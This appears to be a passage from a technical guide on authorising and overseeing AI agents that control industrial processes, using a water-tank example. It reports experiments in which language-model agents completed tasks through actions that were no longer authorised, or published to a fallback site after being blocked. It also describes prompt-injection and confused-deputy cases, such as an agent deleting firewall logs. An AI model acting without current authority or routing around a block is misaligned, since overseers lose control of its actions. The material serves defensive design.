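Authority can be revoked after a command passes its check but before the command takes effect. Suppose the enforcement point accepts a request for 140 m³/h at 12:00:00 and queues it because the radio link to the tank is busy. The manager revokes the grant at 12:00:20, and the PLC receives the command at 12:00:40. Every record of the check is accurate, but the optimiser no longer had authority when the inflow changed.

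*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies, warns about the same weakness. If a system checks permissions only when it starts, an attacker can exploit the stored "allow" decision long after the facts that justified it have changed. In the agencies' hypothetical example, a customer-support agent keeps using stored authorisations after an attacker has taken over one of its components.

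*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, which requires the system to establish authority in the same indivisible step that makes an action take effect. The action needs a grant that is still in force, and the facts the approval depended on must still be true. Any earlier steps must be complete, the request must match the approved action exactly, and nobody may have cancelled the task or process that sent it.

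All of this evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose operator A approves an inflow of 140 m³/h while the level is between 60% and 70%. The level rises to 75%. Operator B approves the same inflow for levels between 70% and 80%, then withdraws the approval. A program that checks separately for an approval still in force and an approval for the current level will find A's for the first and B's for the second, although neither operator now allows the action. Santos-Grueiro labels each piece of evidence with the identifier of its approval so that a program cannot combine evidence from different approvals.

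#### What the experiments found

Santos-Grueiro first looked at 17 security flaws that the makers of three AI agent products had fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with hidden arguments. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in one product, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

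A larger experiment tested whether agents notice when they lose authority. Five language models worked through 18 tasks on software services. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool to look up the current status. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task through an unauthorised action when nothing else stopped it.

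| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. The notices worked well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped much less, mainly because most agents didn't use it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. Most of Qwen's unauthorised actions in the notice column happened because it sent the final command together with the preparatory one, before a notice could arrive.

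Even an attentive agent can act without valid approval, because the owner can withdraw it after the agent's last check. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro withdrew approvals between the first check and the action. Three weaker methods, including a second check by the program sending the request, each allowed the action in all 15 runs. The method that verified authority together with the action blocked it in all 15 runs.

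The study also tested what agents do after a refusal. In a set of programming tasks, the release instructions told agents to publish to a test site if they lost permission to publish to the live one. When the system blocked the live site, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the test site in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. A plant could similarly give its optimiser a separate grant to return the inflow to 100 m³/h, and that grant would remain valid after the manager revokes the wider one.

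The additional check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. The process is fast enough for a tank setpoint, but 50 milliseconds could be too slow inside a fast control loop.

#### Applying it to a controller

Santos-Grueiro tested the method on software services, but older controllers lack the functions it needs. A PLC that supports only basic Modbus can't verify a grant at the moment it changes the setpoint. The closest substitute is an enforcement point directly in front of the PLC that makes its final check immediately before sending the command, with no queue in between. This still leaves a gap of some milliseconds between the check and the setpoint change.

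If the approval service and the controller are separate, the service can issue a single-use permit that expires after a few seconds. An unused permit remains valid until it expires, even if the manager revokes the grant. Differences between the two clocks can extend this period, so a ten-second permit can last up to 12 seconds if each clock may be wrong by one second.

Very short permits cause failures of their own. In one test with 16 simultaneous requests, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds because the sending program alone typically took 342 milliseconds. With ten-second permits, all the requests succeeded when they had separate targets. When all 16 had the same target, only one succeeded, because the first change made the other approvals outdated.

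An approval's conditions can also be too narrow. If an approval is valid only while the tank is exactly 70% full, an inflow of 150 m³/h will invalidate it within 12 minutes by raising the level to 71%. The approval should state a range in which the operator would make the same decision.

Santos-Grueiro used a proof-checking program to verify that the method prevents unauthorised actions. The proof holds only if every command passes through the check and the policy lists every relevant fact, and a real plant is most likely to fall short on these conditions. However, the developers of a rival method report invalid actions in 44.5% of cases for their own reconstruction of the system. Santos-Grueiro replies that they used a different policy and a different final check, so the figure may have little bearing on the original.

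### Passing authority from one agent to another

An AI agent may delegate work to other agents. Suppose a planning agent has a grant to set the inflow of 20 tanks between 50 and 150 m³/h. It delegates control of the example tank's inflow to that tank's optimiser until 18:00, but only between 80 and 120 m³/h. If the optimiser then requests 140 m³/h, the enforcement point should refuse, even though the planning agent could have sent the same command itself.

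To decide this, the enforcement point has to verify the whole chain of authority from the operations manager through the planning agent to the optimiser. The planning agent can pass on only authority that it has. If the manager revokes the planning agent's grant, the optimiser's permission has to end too. CapiscIO's *RFC-008* (2026), a vendor's draft for its own products, describes signed chains in which each step can narrow the authority but never widen it.

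Narrowing each step does not limit the combined inflow of the 20 tanks, which could still exceed what their pumping station can deliver. Either one enforcement point has to track the sum, or the planning agent has to divide a fixed total among the tanks.

Morrison and Whiteside's draft is stricter. It requires the principal to sign a grant that names the agent issuing the command, which seems to rule out a grant that one agent writes for another. The manager would have to sign a separate grant for each optimiser. This is more work, but it leaves a shorter chain for an auditor to verify, and it is practical with only 20 tanks.

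### Deceived agents and shared accounts

A valid grant does not show that a command is a good idea. Suppose a prompt injection leads the optimiser to request 150 m³/h all day. The signature is genuine and the value is within the limits, so the enforcement point accepts the request. Morrison and Whiteside acknowledge that their draft cannot prevent a first malicious action within a grant's scope.

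The grant does limit the damage. At 150 m³/h, a tank that is 70% full gains 50 m³ an hour and takes three hours to reach 85%, where the optimiser's authority ends. Without a limit, the attacker could have set 300 m³/h and reached 85% in 45 minutes. A separate check of the process is needed to determine whether a permitted command makes sense for the plant.

A grant can also limit how often an agent uses it. The AGATE system of Zhang and colleagues can cap the number of uses, the amount per action and the total. If AGATE can't determine the amount of an action, the grant does not apply. The waterworks could allow the optimiser 12 setpoint changes a day and no more than 200 m³ of surplus inflow. AGATE deducts each use before the action takes place, so its count includes permitted actions whether or not they were carried out.

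A person without the authority to do something can persuade an agent that has it to act for them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. In an example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an agent has permission to install updates on a company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this, although the employee's do not.

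A maintenance planner who may only view data could ask an agent to raise the tank's inflow. The enforcement point therefore has to check both who made the request and which agent sent it, and apply the narrower of their permissions. This doesn't help if the request came from a sentence in a document, because no person made it. Only the agent's own permissions then limit what it can do, which is another reason to keep them narrow.

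Shared accounts remove the information these checks depend on. If the optimisers at 20 tanks use the same secret key, an attacker who steals it from one can act as any of them. The manager cannot shut out that one optimiser without stopping the other 19, and the log does not show which of them sent a command. The joint guidance warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations share among several agents or never change. Commands sent under a trusted agent's identity also look legitimate in the logs, which delays detection.

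People share accounts too. A control room may keep one screen logged in as "operator" all day so that nobody has to type a password during an emergency. An approval from that screen proves only that somebody in the room pressed the button. The company could keep the shared login for viewing and emergency actions but require a personal card or code before anyone signs a grant or approves an AI system's command.

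An old PLC may offer only one shared account. The enforcement point can then verify each AI system's key and use the shared account to send commands to the PLC. The PLC's log will show the enforcement point as the sender of every command, so an auditor has to match that log with the enforcement point's records.

### When a revocation arrives late

Many plants isolate their control network from outside networks, and remote sites may lose contact for hours. Morrison and Whiteside treat a long loss of outside connections as the normal case. The enforcement point has to work with stored keys and a stored revocation list, and the company has to state a maximum age for them. Past that age, the enforcement point rejects the AI system's commands.

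Suppose the tank is at a remote site that normally updates its revocation list every few seconds, and the link fails for two hours. The manager revokes the optimiser's grant just after the failure, when the tank is 70% full and the optimiser is holding the inflow at 150 m³/h.

| Maximum age of the list (illustrative) | Surplus water before the revocation takes effect | Time without a working optimiser if its grant was valid after all |
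|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | About 1 m³ | Almost two hours |
| 30 minutes | 25 m³ | 90 minutes |
| 2 hours | 100 m³ | None |

The figures assume that a conventional controller takes over as soon as the enforcement point starts refusing commands. For this tank, two hours would be a reasonable limit, because 100 m³ raises the level only to 80%. A valve that could release a toxic gas might justify a limit of seconds, or no AI control at all during a link failure. The owner can calculate the limit by dividing the largest tolerable physical change by the fastest rate of change the grant permits.

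Short-lived grants are an alternative to revocation lists. If the manager's office renews the optimiser's grant every 30 minutes, it can withdraw the authority by not renewing it. The result during a link failure is the same as in the middle row of the table. Both methods depend on the site's clock. If the clock is ten minutes slow, the optimiser can continue for ten minutes after its grant has expired.

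A local switch that disconnects the AI system works without a network, provided someone is on site or can get there in time. The manager can phone a technician at the tank, who disconnects the optimiser and sets the inflow to 100 m³/h by hand.

Stored keys also need replacing, and plant equipment may stay in service for decades. Morrison and Whiteside call managing keys across many long-lived devices a largely unsolved problem, and their draft does not solve it.

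### What is required and what is advice

The requirements in IEC 62443-3-3 depend on which security level, from 1 to 4, the plant owner has chosen. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse and level 4 against attackers with extensive resources.

| Check at the enforcement point | Requirement in IEC 62443-3-3 | From level |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the person | Identify and authenticate human users | 1, with a unique identity from 2 |
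| Identify the AI system | Identify and authenticate software processes and devices | 2, with a unique identity from 3 |
| Compare the request with the permission | Enforce authorisations | 1 for people, 2 for software as well |
| Obtain a second approval | Support dual approval for actions with a serious effect on the process | 4 |
| Establish afterwards who acted | Determine whether a given person took an action | 3, and for software from 4 |

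At level 2, a waterworks could meet the identification requirement with one account for all its optimisers, but from level 3 each optimiser would need its own identity. The standard does not specify how a command should carry proof of a grant, a gap Morrison's draft is meant to fill.

The standard dates from 2013 and does not cover AI agents as approvers. Its guidance mentions changing the setpoint of a critical process as a case for dual approval, but warns against requiring dual approval for emergency shutdowns. If an AI system proposes closing the inlet and one operator agrees, only one person has made a decision, and a cautious reading of the standard would require two. Morrison and Whiteside's draft has only one person approve a command, so a plant at level 4 would have to add another.

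IEC 62443 becomes binding when a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it. North American grid operators must also follow the NERC CIP standards, which cover large parts of the power system. Neither the zero-trust guidance nor the guidance on AI agents creates new obligations.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published with four other US departments and agencies on 29 April, offers recommendations mainly for federal organisations. Under zero trust, a system keeps checking identity, context and risk instead of trusting a request based on its network location. Basic Modbus works the opposite way. But the agencies say that applying office-style zero trust across all OT is neither reasonable nor feasible. Old devices may fail when scanned, continuous processes leave little time for updates, and many devices keep few logs. An enforcement point in front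 of an old PLC fits this advice because the plant can add it without changing the PLC.

The six agencies wrote their May 2026 guidance on AI agents for IT environments, and mainly for agents built on language models. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies also want people to keep approving high-impact actions. A waterworks that followed this advice would probably not let a language-model agent close the inlet, even if the agent had a valid grant. Whether changing the inflow between 50 and 150 m³/h counts as low-risk depends on the hazard study. The guidance largely doesn't cover an optimiser that uses no language model, but separate keys and a fresh check for every command would protect it just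 as well.

The waterworks can write parts of this advice into its supplier contracts. The optimiser's contract could require that each tank have a separate key, that any setpoint outside the grant be refused, and that all commands stop within 60 seconds of a revocation while the link is working. The waterworks can test each requirement before it accepts the system, for example by revoking a grant and resending the optimiser's last request.

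## Asking a person to approve an action

The company asks a person to judge each request for an action in the "change state" class, even when the AI system has a valid grant. The protection a signed approval adds depends on who gave it, what that person could see and how long they had to think. All figures for the example tank are illustrative.

### What the approver needs

Suppose an AI response agent detects at 14:00 that the water entering the tank has turned cloudy, and asks to close the inlet for two hours. The approver must have the authority to decide this and know the tank well enough to judge the request. That authority may lie with a manager on call at home who does not know that a hospital depends on this tank, while the operator on shift, who may know, cannot approve the closure.

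The approver has to see the exact command, because someone who approves "protect the tank from contamination" has not agreed to any particular valve position or duration. The predicted effect should appear next to the command, since "close inlet" may sound harmless to an approver who hasn't worked out that the tank will be empty in seven hours.

The approver also needs a source of information that does not pass through the AI. An air bubble in a turbidity meter, which measures how cloudy water is, can produce the same reading as dirty water. If the AI relies on that meter, a clear explanation only makes its mistake more convincing. A technician can check the reading by drawing a sample and looking at it.

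Drawing a sample takes perhaps ten minutes, and about 17 m³ of suspect water enters the tank in that time. The company has to decide beforehand whether it can accept that. If it gives the operator 30 seconds to respond, the operator can read the request but not check it.

Refusing an action must leave the plant running. Here the PLC keeps holding the flow at 100 m³/h. Operators would have a strong reason to approve if refusing stopped the AI at all 20 tanks, or if refusing required a written justification while approving took one click.

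### An approval screen for the tank

| Part of the screen | Content (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Command | Close the inlet valve now. The PLC reopens it after two hours and holds 100 m³/h |
| Sender | The response agent, under a grant that expires on Monday |
| Reason | Turbidity at the inlet is 4 units at 13:58, normally below 1 |
| Readings from outside the AI | Level 70% on the main gauge and on the trip's sensor. Turbidity at the treatment works 0.3 units, **which disagrees with the inlet meter** |
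| Predicted effect | Level 50% when the inlet reopens, or 40% if consumers draw 150 m³/h |
| Worst case | Tank empty in seven hours if the inlet stays closed |
| Cost of waiting | About 17 m³ of suspect water every ten minutes |
| If nobody answers | The inlet stays open, and the request goes to the shift supervisor after ten minutes |
| Choices | Approve, refuse, or ask for a water sample |

Reopening the valve is also a control action, so the command includes it. If the operator approved only the closure and nobody was available to approve the reopening, the tank would run dry at 21:00. An ordinary calculation from the flow meters can supply the predicted level, so the agent doesn't need to write that line.

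Small design faults can make an otherwise good screen fail. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports on 92 people, mostly students, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One participant who wanted to close a diagram pressed the emergency shutdown instead, because both buttons were blue. Several of those with an AI adviser did not immediately notice its suggestions, and many forgot to acknowledge them. Some thought the suggestions conflicted with the written procedure and stopped using them. The screen at the tank should therefore show which procedure the request follows and any departure from it.

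### How many requests a person can judge

If the waterworks required approval for every adjustment of the inflow, the optimiser might send a request every 10 minutes. That makes 72 requests in a 12-hour shift, which would take 36 minutes to review at 30 seconds each. If one request in 500 is wrong, a wrong one arrives about every seven shifts. If approvers catch 80% of the wrong requests, one gets through about every 35 shifts, or every two and a half weeks at two shifts a day.

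The company could instead authorise the usual range in advance and ask a person only about actions that change the state of the plant, perhaps twice a shift.

| Illustrative figures | Every adjustment | Only actions that change state |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per shift | 72 | 2 |
| Time for each | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Attention per shift | 36 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Wrong requests, at 1 in 500 | One every 7 shifts | One every 250 shifts |
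| Share the approver catches | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong requests approved | One every 35 shifts | One every 5,000 shifts |

The improvement to one wrong approval every 5,000 shifts, or almost seven years, assumes that five minutes of checking raises the catch rate to 95% and that the AI makes no more mistakes in unusual situations than in routine ones. If one in 50 of the rarer requests is wrong, the approver passes a wrong one every 500 shifts, and each may do far more harm than a poor adjustment. The AI also issues 70 other commands per shift, and about once every seven shifts one of them is still wrong. Nobody looks at these commands individually, so the limits on inflow and level have to contain the errors.

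The load grows with the number of tanks. At 20 tanks, a request every 10 minutes from each would take up an operator's entire 12-hour shift. Even one tank's requests would add to the interruptions the operator already gets from alarms. Under ISA-18.2, a standard for managing alarms, an average of about one alarm per operator every 10 minutes is acceptable, and about two is the most a person can manage.

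### How often people catch wrong advice

The 80% catch rate may be optimistic. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and the students could check its diagnoses against the underlying readings. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. Over 100 minutes, it diagnosed 11 faults correctly, missed two, and then misdiagnosed the last one.

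Of the 23 students in the analysis, 74% made the wrong repair. This tendency to follow automated advice without properly weighing other evidence is called automation bias. Students who caught the mistake had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, while the others had looked at only 49%. But about a fifth of the students who made the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed to disprove the diagnosis. If approvers at the tank did as badly with 72 requests a shift, they would approve a wrong one about every nine shifts.

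Experiencing one kind of failure in training helped students only with that kind of failure. Half the students had seen the aid miss two faults in training. When it first missed a fault in the test, 18% of them overlooked the problem, compared with 80% of the others. But they were just as likely as the others to accept the wrong diagnosis. In an earlier study by the same group, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed faults. Training for approvers should therefore include both wrong requests and missed ones.

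An aid that waits for confirmation is more like an approval screen. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 56 engineering students a revised version of the same task. One group worked by hand. The other groups had an aid that only diagnosed faults, one that also recommended actions, or one that carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its plan. Automation improved performance and reduced workload, but automation bias appeared with all three aids, including the one that required confirmation.

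A second experiment suggested that people follow wrong advice because they check too few readings, dismiss readings that contradict the advice, or look at those readings without taking them in. The last reason is why the tank's screen compares the two turbidity readings and marks the disagreement, instead of just displaying both.

Manzey and colleagues cite two studies with the life-support task in which the share of people who accepted wrong advice ranged from 21% to 75%. They also describe an aviation experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Correct advice improved the pilots' decisions, but with wrong advice they did worse than with none. The effect was stronger when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was. An approval screen always contains a recommended action, so it may help to show the readings first.

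Other control-room experiments have measured the benefits of good advice. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) compared four groups, using 87 of the participants at the formaldehyde plant. The first group had an unsorted alarm list and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI that detected faults early and listed the steps to recover. In two simpler faults at the methanol tank, the fourth group reacted and recovered faster than the third and set off fewer alarms.

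*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 participants on the same simulator, some with AI support and some without. The AI group was faster and reported less workload, but the plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups. It is unclear how the AI affected situational awareness, or how well people understood what was happening, because the abstract reports an increase but the comparison of the groups found lower awareness with AI. The researchers treated the AI's suggestions as optimal, so the comparison does not show whether anyone would have caught a wrong one. Participants who trusted the AI more also reacted faster, which is useful only if the suggestion is right.

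None of these experiments involved asking operators to approve commands from an AI agent, and nearly all the participants in the process-control studies were students. Experienced operators would know their plant better, but they might check less after years of working with reliable automation.

### Alarm floods and lost practice

Requests are hardest to judge when many alarms sound at once. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes. An approval request arriving then would probably have received a glance at most. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)* found that people neglect to check automation when they have manual tasks to do at the same time.

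The third fault at the formaldehyde plant tested such a situation. A cooling failure set off a flood of alarms, and for 18 minutes participants had to keep the reactor from overheating. The AI's advantage largely disappeared. The only significant difference was that the group with the AI acknowledged more alarms than the group without it.

Sorting alarms by priority seemed to help more. Fewer participants let the reactor reach its critical temperature alarm when their list was sorted than when it was unsorted. But Amazu and colleagues ran about 30 statistical tests for each pair of groups, so one or two such differences could arise by chance. A supervisor also told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but nobody concentrated on it exclusively.

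AI can add to the number of alarms, and CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. At the tank, the company could hold back routine approval requests and let the conventional controller manage the inflow whenever more than a set number of alarms are active.

An operator who mostly approves commands also gets less practice at giving them. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students whose aid carried out whole repairs struggled when they had to take over by hand. They had only just learned the task, so the result is better evidence about sudden takeovers than about skills that fade over years. A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, which draws partly on nuclear guidance, states that "user awareness of system state cannot be sustained passively".

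The waterworks could switch the optimiser off for one shift a month and have an operator run the tank by hand. With five operators, each would practise only two or three times a year, so they would probably need sessions on a simulator too.

### Choosing how to involve a person

Approval before each action is only one of the options.

| Arrangement | When it fits | Example at the tank (illustrative) | Main weakness |
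|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Requests are rare and serious, and the process allows time to check | Close the inlet for two hours | Frequent requests lead to automatic approval |
| Approval of a range in advance | Changes are frequent, small and reversible | Set the inflow between 50 and 150 m³/h | Nobody judges the individual command |
| Supervision with a veto | Delay is worse than a mistaken action, and the action is easy to undo | Return the inflow from 300 to 100 m³/h after two minutes | Silence counts as consent |
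| Approval by two people | A mistake could be irreversible or affect many people, and there is time for both to check | Load new control logic into the PLC | The second person may rely on the first |

Approving a range still involves human judgement, but the operations manager exercises it beforehand, while able to consult the hazard study and not responding to an alarm. This usually works best for the optimiser's routine adjustments. It is unsuitable where a single command within the range could do serious harm.

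Under a veto, the AI announces an action and carries it out after a set delay unless somebody objects. If the inflow is wrongly at 300 m³/h, a two-minute delay adds about 7 m³ of unwanted water, whereas waiting for an operator who is away for 20 minutes would add 67 m³. But a veto is dangerous for closing the inlet when the operator is away, because nobody would be there to object or notice the falling level. Morrison and Whiteside's draft also requires a named person's approval for actions that change state, which a veto does not provide.

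There is some evidence that a veto keeps people alert. Manzey and colleagues describe a process-control experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which one aid carried out its repairs unless the operator vetoed them. Participants with this aid spent more time checking its diagnoses than those who had to carry out the recommended actions themselves, and were better at taking over after it failed completely. Differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret.

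Two approvers who each catch 80% of wrong requests would together catch 96% if they judge independently. With 72 requests a shift, a wrong one would then get through about every 174 shifts instead of every 35. But if the second person sees the first approval and catches only a quarter of what the first missed, a wrong request would get through every 46 shifts, even though approval takes twice as much attention. Each approver should therefore judge the request without seeing the other's answer. They should also check different evidence, for example the water sample and the expected demand.

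### A safeguard or a way to move blame

Critics of human approval argue that it can protect a company better than it protects the plant. Suppose an operator near the end of a night shift takes ten seconds to approve the 61st request, and the approved action is wrong. Investigators can blame the operator in the accident report, although the operations manager chose a design that sent 72 requests a shift. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Part of this argument comes from aviation, as her examples include an airliner crash. A company could leave operators to take the blame even while meeting a legal duty of human oversight, such as the one in the EU AI Act.

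CISA and its partners see human involvement as a safeguard because operators know the context and can detect errors in the AI's output. They also say that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety, but "people" could mean the operator, the manager or the supplier.

The life-support experiment by Bahner and colleagues supports both sides. Most participants accepted the wrong diagnosis, but those who habitually checked the readings were much more likely to catch it. The best reply to the critics is that approval works when requests are rare, clear and independently checkable. A request to close the inlet meets those conditions if it comes twice a year and a water sample is available within ten minutes. If requests to move the inflow from 104 to 107 m³/h come every ten minutes, the company should not count a person's approval as protection, because those requests don't meet the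 conditions.

The waterworks can test whether its approvers are a safeguard by occasionally sending them a wrong request that the enforcement point will block whatever they answer. If they catch 14 out of 20, the waterworks cannot credit them in its hazard study with stopping nine mistakes in ten. The operations manager then has to reduce the number of requests, improve the screen or add another safeguard. The company should also state in writing that the manager is responsible for these conditions, and that the approver is responsible only for what they could reasonably have seen and checked in the time they had.

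## Checking a command against what the plant is meant to do

A command can defeat the purpose of the plant even if a valid grant covers it and a careful operator approves it. The optimiser that held the inflow at 50 m³/h to save electricity emptied the example tank in 14 hours without leaving its permitted range. To catch this, the enforcement point needs a machine-readable description of the tank's purpose to compare with commands. All figures for the tank are illustrative.

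### From documents to limits

Plants already have documents that describe what they are meant to do, but these are mostly written for people to read. Operating procedures list the steps operators should take. A control narrative describes in plain language how the control system should behave. A cause-and-effect table lists conditions in rows and the required actions in columns. Engineers can turn these documents into limits on values, rates, sequences and equipment states.

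| Written intent (illustrative) | Source | Limit a computer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Keep four hours' supply in reserve | Control narrative | Value: level at least 40% |
| Change the inflow gradually | Operating procedure | Rate: at most 10 m³/h per minute |
| Flush the inlet pipe after a repair | Operating procedure | Sequence: fill only after the drain valve has been open for ten minutes and has closed again |
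| Hatch open: keep the inlet closed | Cause-and-effect table | Equipment state: refuse any inflow while the hatch switch reads "open" |

Together, the limits describe the safe operating envelope, the range of process states and rates of change within which the plant is known to be safe. Engineers usually set the working limits some distance inside the danger points. *HyPLC* (2019), a method for verifying PLC programs, uses the example of a water-treatment tank where the levels that trigger the valves lie inside the actual safety thresholds.

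An envelope needs more than a permitted range for each setpoint. *OperAItor* gives such ranges for eight control loops in a simulated acetone plant, but notes that a setpoint within its range can still make the process unsafe. In one run, a drum was leaking and an AI agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened.

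Collecting a plant's diagrams, interlock lists and operating limits and putting them into a consistent form is the main cost of deploying a fault-recovery agent, according to Vyas and colleagues. Software can extract some of this information, but they say people still have to review whatever affects safety.

### What a number leaves out

Suppose a fire raises consumption at the tank to 300 m³/h. At the permitted maximum inflow of 150 m³/h, a tank that is 70% full runs dry in 4 hours and 40 minutes. The tank is meant to keep consumers supplied, which now requires more inflow than the limit allows.

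Whether an operator should override the limit depends on why the engineers chose 150. If a higher flow could burst the inlet pipe, the limit has to stay. If they only wanted to slow down an accidental overfill, the limit serves no purpose while the tank is emptying. An operator can't tell the reason from the number alone, so the company should store each limit with the sentence it came from, the reason for it and the conditions in which it applies.

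Somebody also had to decide that "gradually" means 10 m³/h per minute. Other parts of the purpose may have no numerical limit. The waterworks is supposed to deliver safe drinking water, but if the only quality sensor measures turbidity, clear water containing a harmful dissolved chemical meets every limit.

CISA and its partners expect plants to move from fixed thresholds towards anomaly detection as they gain experience. An anomaly detector might flag an unusual combination of readings that no single threshold covers, but engineers can test a fixed threshold more thoroughly.

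### The check while the plant is running

The runtime check has four steps.

1. It reads the current state of the process, including the age and possible error of each reading.
2. It predicts what the command would do.
3. It compares the prediction with the safe operating envelope.
4. It passes, reduces or refuses the command, or hands control to a simpler controller.

In the following examples, the tank has to stay between 400 and 850 m³ for the next hour and consumers draw 100 m³/h.

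| Current state (illustrative) | Request | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 m³ | Inflow 150 m³/h | 750 m³ after an hour | Pass |
| 820 m³ | Inflow 150 m³/h | 870 m³ after an hour | Reduce to 130 m³/h |
| 700 m³, hatch open | Inflow 100 m³/h | Water enters during maintenance | Refuse |
| Two level sensors differ by 5 points | Inflow 120 m³/h | Unreliable | Hand over to the conventional level controller |

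Like the authority check, the runtime check must happen at the moment the command takes effect. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) defines admissibility by both the action and the state at that moment. Koelemij adds that a command also has to suit the operating mode, since a setpoint that works in normal operation could be wrong during start-up.

Reducing a commanded value can invalidate earlier approvals. Suppose an operator approved 150 m³/h to fill the tank before a maintenance job, and the check reduces it to 130. The tank may not be full in time, so the operator might have preferred to postpone the job. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that once one check changes an action, the system must repeat any earlier checks that depended on the original version.

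The prediction can come from fixed rules or a simulation. Vyas and colleagues note that rules are fast and always give the same answer, but do not capture how the process responds. A rule might accept a temperature setpoint that the plant can't reach because cooling is already at full power. A simulation can detect this but takes longer. With OpenAI's GPT-5 nano on one decision schedule, the *OperAItor* agent needed about 8 seconds per decision without validation, 28 with fixed rules and 118 with a simulation. A two-minute delay hardly matters at the tank, which gains less than 2 m³ in that time at an inflow of 150 m³/h, but it might be too long for a faster process.

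If the check rejects a command, the AI system can try again, but the number of attempts should be capped. Vyas and colleagues recommend telling the system which limit the command broke, by how much and on which actuator, because specific feedback leads to an acceptable proposal sooner.

In *From Detection to Action* (2026), control passes to the safety system if the agents find no safe plan in time. At the tank, the conventional level controller is a better fallback than the safety trip. If the trip were needed once a month and failed one time in 100, the tank would overflow about every eight years.

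### Limiting the total gain and the level

A permitted inflow of 150 m³/h still takes the tank from 70% to the trip level in five hours, so the company could require fresh approval for any net gain above 100 m³. At a gain of 50 m³ an hour, the optimiser reaches this limit after two hours, when the tank holds 800 m³. The enforcement point then reduces the inflow to what consumers draw. If this reduction fails and the inflow stays at 150 m³/h, the tank reaches the trip level three hours later.

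The count has to run from the last approval. If it reset at midnight or whenever the optimiser restarted, the tank could gain 100 m³ before the reset and another 100 m³ after it.

The tank also needs a fixed upper limit that gives people time to respond when equipment fails. Suppose the inlet valve sticks fully open and lets in 300 m³/h, a net gain of 200 m³/h. Operators need 30 minutes to reach the site and close a hand valve, and the tank gains 100 m³ in that time. The trip acts at 950 m³, so the control system must send the stop command by 850 m³ to leave operators those 30 minutes if the valve does not respond. The calculation uses the pipe's maximum flow instead of the 150 m³/h in the grant because the limit is for when something has already failed.

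Less favourable assumptions lower the limit.

| Assumptions, each added to the one above (illustrative) | Inflow must stop by |
|---|---|
| Net gain of 200 m³/h, 30 minutes to respond | 850 m³ |
| Consumers draw only 40 m³/h at night, so the net gain is 260 m³/h | 820 m³ |
| The level gauge may read 2 points too low | 800 m³ |
| The valve normally takes 3 minutes to close, so operators notice a failure 3 minutes later | 787 m³ |

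### Simplex, shields and control barrier functions

The Simplex arrangement is one of several ways to keep a controller that engineers cannot fully verify within set limits. It combines a high-performance controller with a simple, well-understood one, and a monitor switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally a way to test new controllers and update control software on safety-critical systems. At the tank, the optimiser would be the high-performance controller and the conventional level controller the simple one. The optimiser can remain unverified because the arrangement limits what it is allowed to do, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

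The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. If the tank is gaining 200 m³/h and the valve takes three minutes to close, up to 10 m³ more can enter after the switch, so switching at 849 m³ would be too late to keep the tank below 850 m³.

The simple controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it reliably recovers. If engineers can prove recovery only for a small region, the monitor has to switch to the simple controller early, which leaves the AI fewer states in which to operate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) addresses this by recalculating the region for the current situation and choosing between several simple controllers.

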